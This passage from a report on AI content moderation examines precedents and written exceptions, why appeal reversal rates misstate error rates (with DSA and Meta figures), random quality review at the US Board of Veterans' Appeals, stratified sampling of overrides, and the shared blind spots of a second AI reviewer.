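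Once a reason has passed these tests, the platform can use the decision as a precedent to guide later ones. The Oversight Board already works partly this way. It cites its earlier decisions, and Meta must consider whether it can apply a ruling to "identical content with parallel context". Software can easily find identical content, but whether the context is parallel depends on the reason for the ruling, so a precedent without a recorded reason is hard to use.

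*Case as Judge* describes a technical approach that decides how to label a new post by a vote of past cases. Each case in a library has a label and a similarity threshold. The program finds the cases that are similar enough to the new post and counts one vote for each case's label. Staff change the policy by relabelling cases. For example, a platform could mark medical appeals as permitted during a shortage and change them back when it ends. An auditor can see exactly which cases produced a decision, but similarity is a weak reason to treat two posts the same way. A scam that copies a hospital's appeal almost word for word would probably receive the same votes as the real appeal.

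Another approach is to put past decisions into the model's prompt. Majumdar and colleagues compared this with giving models Bluesky's written policy. On random posts, Gemini 3.5 did almost as well with typical examples of each kind of violation as with the policy (an F1 score of 0.59 against 0.60). But Gemma 4 took about 6.5 times as long per post with examples.

Models did much worse when the examples were the past violations most similar to the new post. They flagged too many posts, often as rude, probably because the similar examples were all posts that Bluesky had labelled, while the safe examples were not chosen for similarity. A library of overrides could cause the opposite error. If it contains only appeals that the moderator spared, the model may learn to spare anything that looks like an appeal, so the library also needs similar posts that did not deserve an exception.

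Precedents can also narrow what a moderator looks for. In a test on Reddit communities, *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) gave a model only the rules that similar past cases pointed to, instead of all the community's rules. The model's accuracy on harmless comments rose from 63.2 to 87.6 percent, but its accuracy on rule-breaking comments fell from 43.9 to 28.7 percent. Overall accuracy improved slightly, but more violations got through.

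### Turning an override into a written exception

A platform can instead write the reason into its policy as an exception. A hospital can then read the exception before it posts an appeal, instead of having to guess what a library of past cases implies. The auditor can check each use of the exception like any other decision under the rules.

Staff can control such exceptions by recording them in a playbook like LEDGER's, which they can review and whose versions they can track separately from the policy. If they later find that an exception was wrong, they can look up every decision that cited it and have the moderator decide those posts again. Badhe and Tiwari also moved a playbook to a model that had not been used to design it, and the playbook still corrected more decisions than it made wrong. A platform that replaces its AI moderator could therefore keep its exceptions.

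A rule's accuracy can overstate how much it improves decisions. One of LEDGER's rules, on severe slurs, was right in 82 percent of the 117 training decisions that cited it, but in most of those the policy alone would have led to the same answer. The rule corrected only three wrong answers and introduced two errors. A written exception can likewise look reliable because it mostly covers posts that would have stayed up anyway.

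Written exceptions also bring back the rigidity that the power to override was meant to relieve, because they add to the increasingly exacting rules that Chakrabarti and colleagues describe. An exception for "donated medicines" may not cover a hospital that asks for dialysis equipment, though the need is the same. The moderator would then have to remove the post or override the rule again. A platform should therefore keep some power to override even after writing down the exceptions it knows about, and should set end dates for emergency exceptions, as Meta did for Sri Lanka.

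The other danger is that a moderator will copy an early mistake. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of wrongly allowing a certain kind of scam, and 100 such posts arrive. If it decides each one independently, it will make about 10 mistakes. If the first decision binds the rest, there is a 10 percent chance of 100 mistakes and a 90 percent chance of none. The average is still 10, so following precedent does not by itself change the moderator's average accuracy. It makes the moderator treat users more equally, but it also risks a much larger failure.

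Human review does the most good on decisions that set precedents. If the first of 100 decisions binds the rest, a careful review of it protects all 100 posts, whereas reviewing an independent decision corrects only one. If experts reduce the chance of a mistake in that first decision from 10 to 2 percent, the expected number of mistakes across the 100 posts falls from 10 to 2. A platform should therefore have people approve an override before it becomes a precedent, and review it again when circumstances change. An override that hasn't yet been approved can still settle its own case, but it shouldn't guide others.

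## What appeals and random review reveal

Users appeal millions of moderation decisions, and platforms publish how many of them they change. The *reversal rate*, the share of appealed decisions that platforms change on review, is a poor measure of how often a moderator is wrong, because people whose posts were wrongly removed are more likely to appeal than everyone else, and many mistaken overrides lead to no appeal.

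### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Suppose a moderator removes 10,000 posts and 5 percent of the removals are wrong. Users whose posts came down wrongly appeal 20 percent of the time, the rest appeal 2 percent of the time, and reviewers decide every appeal correctly:

| | Removals | Appeals | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| Right | 9,500 | 190 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 290 | 100 |

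The reversal rate is 100 ÷ 290, or about 34 percent, nearly seven times the error rate. If review is perfect, the two are related like this:

reversals ÷ failed appeals = (wrong removals ÷ right removals) × (appeal rate when wrong ÷ appeal rate when right)

The last term is 10 in this example, but an auditor normally doesn't know it. It can also change while the moderator stays the same. If the appeal form became more tiresome and only 5 percent of wrongly treated users completed it, while correctly treated users appealed as before, the reversal rate would fall to 12 percent even though the moderator made just as many mistakes.

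Dividing the reversals by all removals gives a more useful number, here 1 percent. If reviewers don't reverse correct decisions, the error rate is at least this high.

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) has enough detail to compare these rates. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million items in the EU, not counting advertisements and Marketplace listings. It received 2.25 million complaints about such removals and restored 786,034 items. These percentages follow from its figures, and are approximate because some complaints concern earlier removals:

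| Rule | Removals that drew a complaint | Complaints that led to restoration | Removals restored after a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 2.6% | 93.6% | 2.5% |
| Hateful conduct | 21.4% | 11.6% | 2.5% |
| Spam | 3.6% | 27.2% | 1.0% |
| Restricted goods | 13.3% | 39.1% | 5.2% |
| Adult nudity | 13.7% | 55.1% | 7.6% |
| All rules | 9.5% | 34.9% | 3.3% |

Facebook restored the same share of the posts it removed under its cybersecurity rule as under its hateful conduct rule. Its cybersecurity enforcement looks eight times worse by reversal rate, the share of appeals that succeed, because few people appealed those removals and nearly all who did got their posts back.

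According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), more than 90 percent of Facebook's removals worldwide were correct, so about one in ten was wrong. If that rate also held in the EU a few months earlier, and reviewers made no mistakes, then about a third of users whose content was wrongly removed complained, compared with 7 percent of those whose content was correctly removed, and roughly two thirds of the wrong removals were never corrected through a complaint.

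Meta reports that it later undid 4.1 percent of all automated actions on Facebook and Instagram. It warns that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored". For Facebook posts, the rate ranged from 5.9 percent in Slovenian to 23.1 percent in Italian and 24.7 percent in Maltese. The software may be less accurate in Italian than in Slovenian, or Italian users may contest more decisions.

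Reversals are more useful as a warning sign. After launching a new automated tool, Meta tracks how many people appeal and how often they win, and its engineers may investigate if the numbers look abnormal. People's willingness to appeal rarely changes overnight, so a sudden jump probably comes from the tool.

### Who brings a dispute

George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) that the cases that reach trial are mostly close ones, whatever the legal standard. If both sides can predict the result, they will usually settle to save the cost of a trial. When both sides have similar stakes and equally good information, plaintiffs should win about half of the cases that reach trial, whether or not the law is generous to them. If a court becomes more generous to plaintiffs, people settle the cases that are now easy and take weaker ones to trial,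 so the win rate hardly changes.

The 50 percent prediction doesn't apply to content moderation, since platforms don't negotiate with each user and an appeal takes only a few clicks. But users still consider their chances of winning when deciding whether to appeal. If reviewers began making exceptions for satire, people with weaker satire would start to appeal, and the reversal rate could stay the same even though the standard had changed.

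Organisations can also affect the reversal rate through the cases they choose to submit. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes how a non-profit, Vigilia Tech, submitted hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram around a Liverpool–Galatasaray football match. The Centre, an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions, had looked at 20 of them and disagreed with Instagram every time. If Vigilia Tech had chosen subtler abuse, Instagram would probably have a lower reversal rate for the same moderation.

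Complicated forms lead some people to give up on reporting content. HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, counted five clicks to report a threat on Facebook as a breach of Facebook's rules, but at least 15 to report it as illegal (*Rights without reach*, 2025). The same report cites a user study by Das NETTZ (2025), in which people abandoned 27 percent of the reports they began through the channel for illegal content. Some felt overwhelmed by the choices or didn't know how to continue.

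### Overrides that nobody contests

Appeals are even less informative about overrides than about ordinary removals:

| Mistake | Who might complain | Why a complaint may not reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The moderator spares a post that should come down | Someone who reported the post, or whom it harms | They don't know that the moderator made an exception |
| The moderator refuses a deserved exception | The author | A reviewer confirms that the post breaks the rule |
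| The moderator removes a permitted post | The author | A reviewer may stretch a broad rule to cover it |

Meta refused to tell people when a post they reported stayed up under an allowance. They can still ask for another review, but they will argue that the post breaks the rule, which Meta's staff already accept. They would need to dispute the reason for the exception, which they haven't seen. If nobody reported the post, as with the Sri Lankan appeal for medicines, there may be no one to complain. A moderator could make 1,000 overrides, 200 of them wrong, without anyone appealing.

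When an AI moderator removes a post that deserved an exception, the author knows about the removal and can appeal. But a frontline reviewer who has no power to make exceptions will uphold the removal, and the platform will then count it as a correct decision. An appeal can reveal the mistake only if the reviewer is also allowed to consider exceptions.

Appeals work best when a moderator has removed a permitted post. The person who posted it has good reason to appeal, and a careful reviewer who finds no broken rule will restore it.

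### What Articles 20 and 21 require

Under Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, all but the smallest online platforms must let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Users can challenge removals, account suspensions and decisions to leave up a reported post. If a complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. The article, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, also requires platforms to give reasons when they reply. Appropriately qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means".

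An AI system may therefore sort complaints or draft replies, but it may not handle them without human involvement. The text doesn't specify how closely a person must review each case. Someone who approves a hundred AI recommendations at a time might arguably satisfy the wording while adding nothing to the review. Fast decisions give some reason for concern, though they don't prove that no human took part. Meta reported a median decision time of 0.9 hours for complaints to Facebook or Instagram in the first half of 2025, and HateAid found that X decided 88 percent of its complaints in under an hour. The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) includes a question to the European Commission about how it enforces the ban.

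Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports that the Commission has also provisionally found that Meta's appeals process makes it hard for users to explain themselves or supply evidence. Meta denies breaking the law. Being able to supply evidence matters a great deal for exceptions, which often depend on facts outside the post. For example, a hospital that can't attach proof of a shortage has little chance of showing that it deserves an exception.

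Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. Users pay nothing or a nominal fee, and the body must decide within 90 days, or 180 in complex cases, according to the Czech regulator CTU's page *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*. If the user wins, the platform pays all the fees, according to the European Commission. Both sides must engage in good faith, but the decision is not binding, and the user can still go to court.

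### Current figures and their denominators

Published reversal rates run from about 10 to nearly 90 percent, largely because they are shares of different things:

| Decisions reviewed | Period | Denominator | Changed or found wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to very large platforms | July–December 2025 | 45.3 million decided complaints | 39.1% |
| Complaints to all platforms under the Act | First two years | 165 million appealed decisions | 30% |
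| Facebook removals | January–June 2025 | 2.25 million complaints | 34.9% |
| Facebook posts left up after a report | January–June 2025 | 1.94 million complaints | 9.8% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, content reviewed | April 2025–March 2026 | 2,907 decisions | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, all decisions | April 2025–March 2026 | 10,285 decisions | 88% |
| All out-of-court bodies | July–December 2025 | 7,770 decisions | 85.5% |

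The 30 percent comes from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The figures for the second half of 2025 come from Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which adds up the platforms' own reports. The total leaves out Google Search, which received 17.8 million complaints but disclosed no outcomes. It includes shopping sites such as SHEIN, which reversed 93.5 percent of the decisions users contested.

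TikTok reversed 46.2 percent and YouTube 9.6 percent. YouTube may be more accurate, its reviewers may be harder to persuade, or it may get more unfounded complaints. Some evidence supports the last explanation, since YouTube issued 1.5 million suspensions for plainly unfounded complaints in those six months.

The out-of-court figures need even more care because in 7,378 cases, Appeals Centre Europe never received the content from the platform and decided for the user by default. These cases, mostly about suspended accounts, are evidence that platforms don't cooperate, but they don't show whether the original decisions were right. When the Centre did see the content, it disagreed with the platform in 52 percent of cases about removed content and 63 percent of cases about content left up. Maynard's 85.5 percent figure does not separate default decisions from the rest.

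Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, describe the same problem at User Rights, a body in Berlin. It found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of concluded proceedings, but in 72.1 percent of those with a substantive legal review. Winning doesn't guarantee a remedy either. The content ended up as User Rights recommended in about 90 percent of cases at TikTok and about 13 percent at Meta's platforms. (Two of the authors work for User Rights, and the others for a company that sells moderation software.)

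Platforms may well be too strict in applying their rules on restricted goods, the kind of rule that the Sri Lankan union's post broke. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with 65 of 100 removals under these rules, but with none of 19 decisions to leave a post up. The Centre judges decisions against a platform's own policies, including any exceptions, but it does not report how many of the 65 involved a missed exception rather than a misread rule.

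The Oversight Board is the least suitable source for an error rate, because it picks a small number of difficult and important cases. Meta also sometimes changes its decision after the Board selects a case, as it did with the Urdu newspaper's report on the Taliban, so the overturn rate depends on whether it includes those cases. Meta's headline figure is about the Board's recommendations, not its case decisions. Meta says that by the end of 2025 it had committed to implement, or explore implementing, 80 percent of the 326 recommendations it had answered.

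### A field test with posts judged in advance

HateAid's test avoids some of these problems because its qualified lawyers had judged each post very likely to be illegal before HateAid reported it. Between April 2024 and July 2025, HateAid reported 301 posts to Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X. When a platform left a post up, HateAid often complained, and it took 50 cases to out-of-court bodies.

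Platforms removed a little under half of the posts after the first report. Internal complaints succeeded 24 percent of the time in 2024 and 7.2 percent in 2025. The success rate fell from 37.5 to 6 percent at Facebook and from 33 percent to zero at Instagram. Meta's platforms decided complaints much faster in 2025 and rejected nearly all of them. After all the remedies HateAid tried, 57 percent of the posts were gone.

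A low reversal rate can mean that the moderator makes few mistakes or that the reviewers repeat them, and the rate alone doesn't show which. If HateAid's lawyers were right, every complaint should have succeeded, so the 7.2 percent reversal rate would mean that reviewers repeated most of the platforms' mistakes. HateAid acknowledges that its results are not representative. It made only 134 internal complaints, and some of the posts may have been less clearly illegal than its lawyers thought.

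An auditor can test overrides the same way, by submitting posts whose correct outcome a panel has already agreed on, including some that break a rule but plainly deserve an exception. The auditor can then appeal any removals.

### Random checks at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The best test of whether checking a random sample of decisions improves them comes from the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, whose judges decide claims by veterans who have been refused benefits. For nearly 15 years, the Board randomly picked 5 to 10 percent of its judges' draft opinions for "quality review". Full-time staff attorneys read the drafts, and if they found a legal error they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before the decision went out. The programme was meant to measure accuracy and to reduce the number of decisions that a higher court sent back.

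*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used records of nearly 600,000 cases to compare decisions that had gone through review with those that had not. Attorneys reviewed randomly chosen drafts, so the two groups contained similar cases and veterans. Selection therefore affected both groups alike, and a difference in later reversals would show the effect of the review.

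The researchers found that the review programme had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. They think its two aims conflicted, because the Board wanted to report a high accuracy rate and reviewers lowered that rate when they found many errors. SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, a commentary from Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that the Board reported 94 percent accuracy for 2018, a year in which it decided 62 percent more cases than the year before. If reviewers object to only 6 drafts in 100, they cannot correct errors in the other 94, including any that would lead a court to send the case back.

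The study tested random review as a way to correct decisions, so it doesn't show that such review is useless. A sample can measure errors well without reducing them. Even a perfect check of 5 to 10 percent of cases leaves the rest as they were unless somebody uses the findings to change how judges decide. The US Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, found in 2023 that the Board still hadn't fully assessed the causes of its common errors.

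A platform should therefore keep its reviewers separate from the team that runs the moderator, and should not reward the reviewers for reporting high accuracy. It can also copy the experiment by randomly selecting some proposed overrides for a second check before they take effect, then comparing the checked and unchecked decisions. It should count errors per decision in each group, not per appeal.

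### Sampling overrides, refusals and ordinary decisions

An audit of overrides needs cases that nobody appealed. But a plain random sample would contain hardly any overrides. If a moderator makes a million decisions in a month and 2,000 of them are overrides, a sample of 1,500 would include about three. The auditor should instead draw separate random samples of:

- overrides, where the moderator found a violation and made an exception
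- refusals, where it found a violation and made no exception
- ordinary decisions, where it found no violation and left the post up

(If the moderator may also remove permitted posts, those overrides need a sample of their own.) Suppose reviewers examine 500 of each:

| | Decisions in the month | Sampled | Wrong in sample | Estimated wrong in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 2,000 | 500 | 100 | 400 |
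| Refusals | 48,000 | 500 | 30 | 2,880 |
| Ordinary decisions | 950,000 | 500 | 5 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,500 | 135 | 12,780 |

Simply dividing 135 by 1,500 would give an error rate of 9 percent, which is far too high because the sample contains so many overrides. The auditor has to weight each sample by its group's share of all decisions:

error rate = (0.002 × 20%) + (0.048 × 6%) + (0.95 × 1%) ≈ 1.3%

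The separate rows are often more useful than the total. If the errors among the refusals are all missed exceptions, the moderator wrongly refused seven times as many exceptions as it wrongly granted. It may need to make more exceptions and choose them better. A platform that examined only the overrides, which have by far the highest error rate, might instead tell the moderator to make fewer.

Each part of the estimate has its own uncertainty. If *W* is a group's share of all decisions, *p* its error rate in the sample and *n* the number sampled, then:

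standard error = √[sum over the groups of W² × p(1 − p) ÷ n]

This comes to 0.43 percentage points, so the true error rate probably lies between about 0.4 and 2.1 percent. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the ordinary decisions, because they are so numerous. Reviewing 5,000 of them instead of 500 would narrow the range to about 1.0 to 1.6 percent. Reviewing more overrides would barely change the range, but it would help show how good the overrides are.

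The ordinary decisions can also contain hidden overrides, which the moderator recorded as "no violation". If reviewers find two among the 500, the best estimate is 3,800 in the month, nearly twice the number of recorded overrides. With only two cases, though, the true number could be from about 500 to 14,000. The auditor can narrow this range by having an independent model apply the rules to all the posts in the ordinary group, then sampling more heavily from those where it found a violation. Those posts form a fourth group with its own weight.

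The system should pick cases at random as it makes each decision, so that staff can't choose them and the sample includes decisions made during short-lived faults. In late 2025, Meta had a bug that more than doubled its false positives for what it called a very brief period. A sample from one day each month would probably have missed it.

Reviewers should not see the moderator's decision or its reasons. The attorneys at the Board of Veterans' Appeals read the judge's draft, which may have made them more inclined to accept it. Reviewers should receive overrides, refusals and ordinary decisions in one mixed queue, because a reviewer who knows that a case is an override already knows what the moderator decided. As in the other tests, reviewers need the policy and background information from the time of the decision, and should decide how the written rule applies before considering an exception.

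### Reviewers who disagree

Reviewers also make mistakes, and when the moderator is usually right, reviewers' mistakes can outnumber the moderator's. Suppose the moderator is wrong on 50 of 1,000 posts and a reviewer misjudges 10 percent of posts at random. The reviewer would object to 45 of the 50 wrong decisions, but also to 95 of the 950 correct ones. The audit would report an error rate of 14 percent instead of 5 percent.

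A second reviewer who works separately removes most of these false alarms. If the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, both will object to about 50 posts, of which about 40 are real errors. They will disagree on 180 posts, which can go to a third person or to a discussion.

The auditor shouldn't force every disagreement into a right answer. GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) notes that the veterans' agency itself accepted that equally competent adjudicators could reach different decisions on the same evidence. The same is true of exceptions, as the Oversight Board's split over the torn passport shows. For 500 overrides, an honest report might look like this:

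| Reviewers' view of the override | Number |
|---|---|
| Both think it was right | 370 |
| Both think it was wrong | 70 |
| They disagree | 60 |

The share of wrong overrides then lies between 14 percent (70 ÷ 500) and 26 percent (130 ÷ 500), depending on how the auditor counts the disagreements. If the reviewers still disagree after discussing a case, the auditor can record that either decision was defensible. Many such cases suggest that the platform hasn't explained what its exceptions are for.

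Two reviewers can also agree because they share a mistake. If both learned the policy from the same training slides, or neither knows the Tamil-speaking community that a post comes from, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Retraining reviewers can also change the results. Meta reported that adult nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent of views in late 2025 because changes to its reviewers' training and workflow affected how they labelled the samples. Auditors can detect such changes in labelling by giving reviewers some old cases again, as they would with an AI moderator.

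### Review by a second AI model

A second AI model could review every decision for much less than people would cost, but it may share the first model's errors. Suppose each model is wrong on 500 of 10,000 decisions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only about 25, and the second model would catch 95 percent of the first one's mistakes. If they are both wrong on 300, the results look like this:

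| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First model right** | 9,300 | 200 |
| **First model wrong** | 200 | 300 |

With only two possible decisions, the models disagree on 400 posts. An auditor who treated the second model as correct would report an error rate of 4 percent, close to the true 5 percent. But half of the supposed errors would be correct decisions, and the audit would miss the 300 mistakes that both models made.

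Buying the second model from another company may not solve this. An earlier study of speech suppression found that moderation systems from five developers all tended to flag harmless text about non-Christian religions. If two such systems checked each other, the removal of a harmless post about Islam could easily pass as correct. Meta says it is already using AI to help measure how common violating posts are, while it hands more of its moderation to AI. If related models do both jobs, a kind of violation that they all miss will also be missing from the platform's statistics.

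To estimate how many errors the models share, people have to review some of the decisions on which the models agree. In this example the models agree on 9,600 posts, and a random sample of 500 would contain about 16 shared errors, which scales up to roughly 300 (16 ÷ 500 × 9,600). Reviewers who looked only at disagreements would find none of these errors, even though that seems the efficient use of their time.
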